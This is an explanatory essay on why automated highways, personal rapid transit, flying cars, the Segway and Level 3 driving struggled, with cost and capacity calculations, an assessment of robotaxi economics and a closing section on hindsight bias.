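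In August 1997 the consortium gave public rides on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego. Engineers had set several thousand magnets into the road surface. Eight Buicks followed the magnets at freeway speed in a tight line called a platoon, with radar holding the gaps at 21 feet, as ScienceBlog (1997) reported.

The short gaps were the main attraction, because they let a lane carry more cars:

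cars per hour = nv / (nL + (n − 1)g + G)

Here *n* is the number of cars in a platoon, *v* their speed, *L* the length of a car, *g* the gap between cars and *G* the gap between platoons. Eight 17-foot cars with 21-foot gaps between them take up 283 feet. If the next platoon follows 200 feet behind at 65 mph (343,200 feet an hour), the lane carries about 5,700 cars an hour. The consortium assumed 2,200 an hour for human drivers.

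The platoons needed a lane to themselves to get that gain. In the consortium's models, capacity rose little when automated cars shared lanes with ordinary ones.

Suppose a motorway has four full lanes carrying 8,800 cars an hour, and the authorities reserve one lane for automated cars. If 5 per cent of drivers own such a car, 440 cars an hour use the reserved lane. The other three lanes can carry only 6,600, so the road carries 7,040 cars an hour, a fifth fewer than before. The road carries 8,800 again only when a quarter of drivers own an automated car, but few people would buy one before the lane existed.

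Building an extra lane would avoid the loss, but the consortium estimated that it would cost about as much as a car-pool lane. State officials doubted they could justify the expense for a minority of drivers. At a workshop in Minneapolis in 1996, the consortium wanted help choosing between designs, but participants preferred to discuss whether automated highways were worth having.

The department already had doubts before the San Diego rides, and in December 1997 it said it would withdraw its funding. It wanted to spend the money on collision warnings and other aids that could help drivers sooner. The Transportation Research Board's committee agreed. It also blamed the seven-year schedule and the consortium's conflicting duties to judge automated highways objectively and to promote them. Federal money had also fallen short, so the need for new lanes was not the only cause.

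One team in San Diego, from Carnegie Mellon University, showed cars and buses that relied on their own sensors. This approach did little to increase road capacity, but a car that needs no special equipment in the road can be useful to the first person who buys one.

### Personal rapid transit: small cars, large systems

Personal rapid transit was meant to combine the privacy of a taxi with a track free of traffic. Passengers would board a small driverless car and travel nonstop to the station they chose.

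The best-known example opened in 1975 in Morgantown, West Virginia, where it connects West Virginia University's campuses with the town centre. The first phase cost more than $60 million, several times the original estimate. An extension later in the decade brought the system to five stations and 8.7 miles of track. It has about 70 cars and has carried around 15,000 passengers on a busy day.

Morgantown's cars hold about 20 people, so the system is closer to a fleet of small driverless buses than to private taxis. With one car every 15 seconds, a track can carry 4,800 passengers an hour. If each car carried only 1.5 people, as a taxi might, the same track would need 3,200 cars an hour, or one every 1.1 seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes 36 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.7 seconds without braking. The cars would therefore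 have to run much closer together than their stopping distance.

The number of possible trips also grows faster than the number of stations. Five stations allow 5 × 4 = 20 trips, and a hundred stations allow 9,900. A city network needs junctions where cars can merge at speed, and it has to keep moving empty cars to stations where people are waiting.

In Aramis, a French project that began around 1970, the engineering company Matra and the Paris transport authority, RATP, designed small cars that would travel together like a train without touching. Electronics would control the spacing between the cars, and each car could leave the group at a junction for its own destination. Matra tested early versions near Orly airport in 1973, and the cars later grew from four seats to ten. The backers ended the project in November 1987, soon after a test centre opened in Paris.

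The sociologist Bruno Latour interviewed the people involved and wrote *Aramis, or the Love of Technology* as a detective story about who had killed Aramis, but he found no single culprit. Engineers, officials and politicians wanted different things from the project, and he argued that they had stopped making the design changes needed to keep one another's support. In his view, the technology was not inherently workable or unworkable, and its success depended on how much work and compromise people were willing to put in.

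Latour explains well why nobody simplified Aramis in time, but the spacing problem would have been hard even if everyone had agreed. Matra had more success with VAL, a driverless metro that opened in Lille in 1983. VAL kept the automation but dropped individual trips. Its short trains ran along a fixed line and stopped at every station.

Personal rapid transit has worked on a small scale. Heathrow Airport opened a system in 2011 with 21 pods running between a car park and Terminal 5. A system with few stations and predictable demand avoids most of the difficulties of a city network.

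### Flying cars: the pilot and everything else

Moulton Taylor, an engineer in Washington state, first flew his Aerocar in 1949. On the road, it towed its folded wings and tail as a trailer. At an airfield, the owner could attach them in a few minutes and take off. American regulators certified the design in 1956, and a manufacturer agreed to produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers. He found about half that number, and only six Aerocars were built.

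Every owner of the Aerocar, a flying car, had to be a pilot. An American private pilot licence requires at least 40 hours of flight time, and most people take longer. Flying in cloud requires a further qualification, so a commuter with only the basic licence might have to drive to work on a grey morning.

Flying is also a harder skill to keep up than driving, and mistakes are more dangerous. Private and other small-scale flying in the United States has about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours in the air. At 120 mph, that is one every 12 million miles, whereas road vehicles are involved in a fatal crash about once every 59 million miles.

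Automation can take over much of this work. Modern flight computers keep an aircraft with many rotors level while the pilot uses a joystick, and some aircraft need no pilot on board. EHang's EH216-S, a Chinese two-seater, flies a planned route while staff supervise from the ground. China certified the design in 2023 and in 2025 licensed two companies to carry paying passengers. The aircraft's range of about 30 kilometres (19 miles) suits sightseeing better than commuting.

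Other makers avoid the need for a pilot's licence by building very light aircraft. Pivotal's Helix, a single-seater that costs about $190,000, counts as an ultralight in the United States, so its owner doesn't need one. But US ultralight rules forbid flying over towns and other crowded areas, where a commuter would most want to use it. Alef Aeronautics began building a $300,000 flying car for customers in late 2025, but designed it to drive at only about 25 mph on the road.

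Most of the money has gone into electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. The Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any by the start of 2026, although it had set up a programme to let some operate before certification. The first American models, from companies such as Joby and Archer, will carry a professional pilot, so passengers will not need to learn to fly, but the pilot takes up a seat and has to be paid. Two German developers, Lilium and Volocopter, filed for insolvency in late 2024.

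Removing the pilot would leave the energy needed to stay in the air. The least power that can hold an aircraft in a hover is

P = √(W³ / (2ρA))

where *W* is its weight in newtons, *ρ* is the density of air and *A* is the area its rotors sweep. A two-tonne aircraft weighs 19,600 newtons. With 20 square metres of rotor area and air at 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, it needs at least 392 kilowatts. If the rotors and motors waste 30 per cent of the power, the battery has to supply 560 kilowatts, compared with about 20 for an electric car at 70 mph. Two minutes of hovering would use 19 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive the car about 60 miles.

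Larger rotors reduce the power needed and the noise, but they make the aircraft too wide for a road. Air taxi designers can accept that width because their aircraft don't drive on roads. Joby reports that its aircraft produces about 45 decibels on the ground when cruising 500 metres overhead, which is quieter than a normal conversation. Take-off and landing are louder, and residents near a landing site would hear them many times a day.

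Airspace is also a limit. Near busy airports, controllers normally keep aircraft at the same height at least 3 nautical miles (3.5 miles) apart. At 120 mph, a single route would carry about 35 aircraft an hour, while a motorway lane carries some 2,200 cars. Automated traffic control could allow smaller gaps, but regulators would need evidence that it would remain safe if a communications link or computer failed.

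Automation therefore removes the need for skill more easily than it removes the other limits. A driverless car with a serious fault can often stop where it is, but an aircraft has to stay under control until it lands and have enough energy left to reach a landing site. Ice and strong gusts can make an aircraft uncontrollable whether a computer or a pilot is flying it.

### The Segway: a small gain at a high price

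The Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the inventor Dean Kamen introduced in December 2001, took almost no skill to ride. The rider stood on a platform between the wheels and leaned forward to go and back to slow down, while gyroscopes and motors kept the vehicle upright. Kamen expected to be selling 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. The company had sold only about 6,000 by September 2003, when it recalled all of them. It had sold around 140,000 by the time it stopped making the original design in 2020.

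A Segway cost about $5,000, weighed around 38 kilograms and had a top speed of 12.5 mph. At that speed, a one-mile trip takes about 5 minutes, compared with 20 on foot. But a cyclist riding at 10 mph needs only 6 minutes, and a bicycle might cost a tenth as much and is easier to carry upstairs. Police forces, warehouses and tour companies found uses for the Segway because their staff or customers spent hours at a time moving slowly on level ground.

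Segway riders also had no obvious place to ride. The machine was fast and heavy for a pavement but slow for a road, and San Francisco banned it from pavements before most residents had seen one.

Electric scooters later faced complaints similar to those about the Segway but still became popular. Americans took 38.5 million trips on shared scooters in 2018, according to the National Association of City Transportation Officials. A scooter gave much the same ride as a Segway, but it cost a few hundred dollars to buy or a few dollars to hire, and a commuter could carry it onto a train. People wanted a small electric vehicle for short trips, but not at the Segway's price and weight.

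### Level 3: paying for time in traffic jams

Conditional automation (Level 3) allowed drivers to look away from the road for the first time. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. BMW followed in Germany in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3. In 2026 both companies left Level 3 out of their updated flagship cars, the Mercedes S-Class and the BMW 7 Series.

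| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €5,000 to €7,000 for three years in Europe; $2,500 a year in the United States | €6,000 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h (37 mph) in Germany, raised to 95 km/h (59 mph) in late 2024; 40 mph in the United States | 60 km/h |
| Where it worked | German motorways; approved freeways in California and Nevada | German motorways |
| Other limits | In the United States, daylight and good weather only | No rain, roadworks or temperatures below 3°C |

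The Mercedes prices come from Jones (2024), *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*. BMW's price and the German speed limits come from Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's other limits come from a BMWBlog report, which lists a lower price of €5,110.

These conditions had to hold at the same time. Suppose our commuter drives for 300 hours a year. She spends 40 per cent of that time on approved motorways, and a quarter of her motorway time is slow enough for the system. If 70 per cent of that is in daylight and 80 per cent of what remains is in good weather, she can use the system for

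300 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 17 hours a year.

At $2,500 a year, she pays about $150 for each hour she can spend answering email. The shares are invented, and someone who sits in the same traffic jam every day in sunny weather would pay much less per hour. But a few ordinary restrictions can leave very little usable time.

Early sales were poor. Jones found that California had 65 cars with Drive Pilot for sale in April 2024 and that only one had sold. The count came four months after the launch and excluded Nevada, so it is weak evidence of longer-term demand. BMW's experience is more informative because its system was on sale for two years. Joachim Post, the company's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable", as quoted by BMWBlog.

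Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller similarly said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers when a better one was two or three years away, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that getting approval state by state in America was complicated. It had also ended its contract for lidar sensors with Luminar, which later went bankrupt. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, says the loss of this supplier limited any expansion of Drive Pilot.

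Level 3 is expensive because the car must drive safely without help until the driver has taken over. It needs backup steering, braking and power, and the manufacturer must test the system thoroughly and accept liability while it is on. S&P Global argues that these costs, along with the narrow conditions in which the systems could be used and slow changes to national laws, made the first Level 3 systems commercially unsustainable.

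The carmakers' own Level 2 systems also took away much of the reason to buy Level 3. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW charges €1,450 for the Level 2 system in its iX3, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). It is cheaper than Level 3 and works in far more places, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Buyers seem to have preferred a little help on most trips to not having to watch the road on a few. This is a mixed result for safety, because it leaves more people supervising a car that steers itself.

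Stellantis also shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, and Honda dropped its Traffic Jam Pilot, according to CarExpert's *BMW axing eyes-off autonomous driving technology on flagship*. Honda had leased just 100 cars with that system, all in Japan.

Carmakers are still working on Level 3. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a version for speeds of up to 81 mph, which would be usable on most motorway trips. The higher speed would remove one of the tightest limits on Drive Pilot, but the system would have to detect things farther ahead and give the driver more warning. GM plans to offer Level 3 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, according to Mobility Engineering's *GM Announces SAE Level 3 Autonomy and SDV Technology*. Carmakers in China are running Level 3 trials on public roads, but TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) describes these as tests to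 support government policy and later Level 4 work rather than commercial launches.

### Robotaxis against the same obstacles

Robotaxis avoid several of these problems. They use roads that already exist, and passengers need no more skill than in an ordinary taxi. A rider also pays only for the trip. If it's snowing or the destination is outside the service area, she can take another taxi, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car has already paid for sensors she can't use that day.

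The operator also gets far more use out of those sensors. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles that June, which works out to roughly 145 miles a day for each car. At an average of 15 mph, each car drives for nearly 10 hours a day, or about 3,500 hours a year, compared with our commuter's 17 hours of Level 3.

Robotaxi service is growing quickly and has become an ordinary way to get around parts of a few cities, but it has not reached mass use. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. It has since reached about 4 million miles a week, twice the figure for autumn 2025. At that pace, it would cover about 204 million miles in a year, or one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis in October 2026, and Apollo Go in China reports more than 118 million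 miles without a driver.

People seem to value robotaxi rides. In late 2025, Waymo rides in the San Francisco Bay Area cost $19.69 on average, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to the price-comparison company Obi. Some customers were probably paying for the novelty or for having the car to themselves. Even so, the first robotaxis, unlike the first Segways, could attract plenty of customers without being the cheapest choice.

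It is much less clear whether the fares cover the costs. Waymo doesn't publish its profit or loss. Its parent company, Alphabet, combines Waymo's results with those of several other ventures, and the group lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion.

A rough calculation shows why size matters so much. A taxi driver who earns $20 and covers 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If each assistant cost $30 an hour and each car drove 145 miles a day, remote assistance would cost about 12 cents a mile. If a robotaxi cost $60,000 more than an ordinary taxi and lasted 250,000 miles, the extra cost would add 24 cents a mile. Counting only these costs, the robotaxi is nearly a dollar a mile cheaper.

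But the company also has to pay its engineers, however many cars it runs. If engineering and other fixed costs came to a hypothetical $2 billion a year, they would add $9.80 to every mile at Waymo's current pace. With ten times the mileage, they would add 98 cents, about as much as the robotaxi saves by having no driver. Empty miles, cleaning and depots would raise the break-even point further.

Growth creates its own difficulties, as it did for personal rapid transit. Each new city needs maps, charging, depots and local staff, and may have unfamiliar weather or traffic laws. Waymo's problems with school buses, unlit traffic lights and closed lanes emerged as its service grew. Losing access to freeways in November 2026 made its longer trips slower and so less attractive. This is a milder form of the problem that Level 3 had, because most city trips don't need a freeway.

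Cruise's robotaxis also avoided the old obstacles, since they used existing roads and required no skill from passengers, but the business still failed. GM had put about $10 billion into Cruise before shutting it down after the San Francisco crash and the loss of its permits. EVXL's *GM Announces Eyes-Off Driving For Cadillac Escalade IQ In 2028* (2025) presents GM's Level 3 plan as a bet that privately owned cars offer a clearer path to profit than robotaxis. BMW and Mercedes, however, had found that private owners would not pay enough.

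### How hindsight distorts these stories

Once we know that something failed, its failure can easily look inevitable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending, and told another group nothing about the outcome. People who were given an ending tended to judge it more likely than those who were not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

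Knowing that an invention failed can make the reasons seem obvious. We notice the Segway's price and weight now because we know it failed, but in 2001 several experienced investors knew both and still expected enormous sales.

Successful technologies have also faced each of the obstacles in this section. In 1904 only about 7 per cent of America's rural roads had any kind of hard surface, so cars needed new infrastructure at least as much as automated highways did. Driving takes weeks or months to learn, yet most adults in rich countries have learned it. People kept joining telephone networks even though the networks became much more complicated as they grew.

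The details of an obstacle matter more than its general type. An early car could travel on a dirt road, slowly and uncomfortably, so its first owner benefited before anyone paved the road, while the owner of a car built for platoons gained almost nothing until there was a lane for it. The difference seems real, but it rests on two cases chosen with their outcomes already known. A proper test would score many inventions on infrastructure, complexity, skill and benefit before anyone knew which would succeed, and nobody has done that for these cases.

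An invention that fails because it came too early can also look like a bad idea. In 1997 nobody could buy the sensors and computers that a modern robotaxi uses, so the San Diego engineers had good reason to put magnets in the road. The prospects for Level 3 might look very different in ten years if sensors become cheap and the cars can drive at full motorway speed in the rain.

Robotaxis' success or failure can still be predicted before the outcome is known. If Waymo closed in 2030, people could say that its remote staff, costly sensors and trouble with roadworks had made failure inevitable, but the same facts would look like early difficulties if it were carrying a tenth of all city trips by then. A more useful forecast would specify now which results would point to which obstacle. For example, if the fleet grows tenfold and fares still don't cover the cost of a trip, the obstacle is cost.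 If fares do cover it but cities keep restricting the cars, the obstacle is how the cars behave around other road users.
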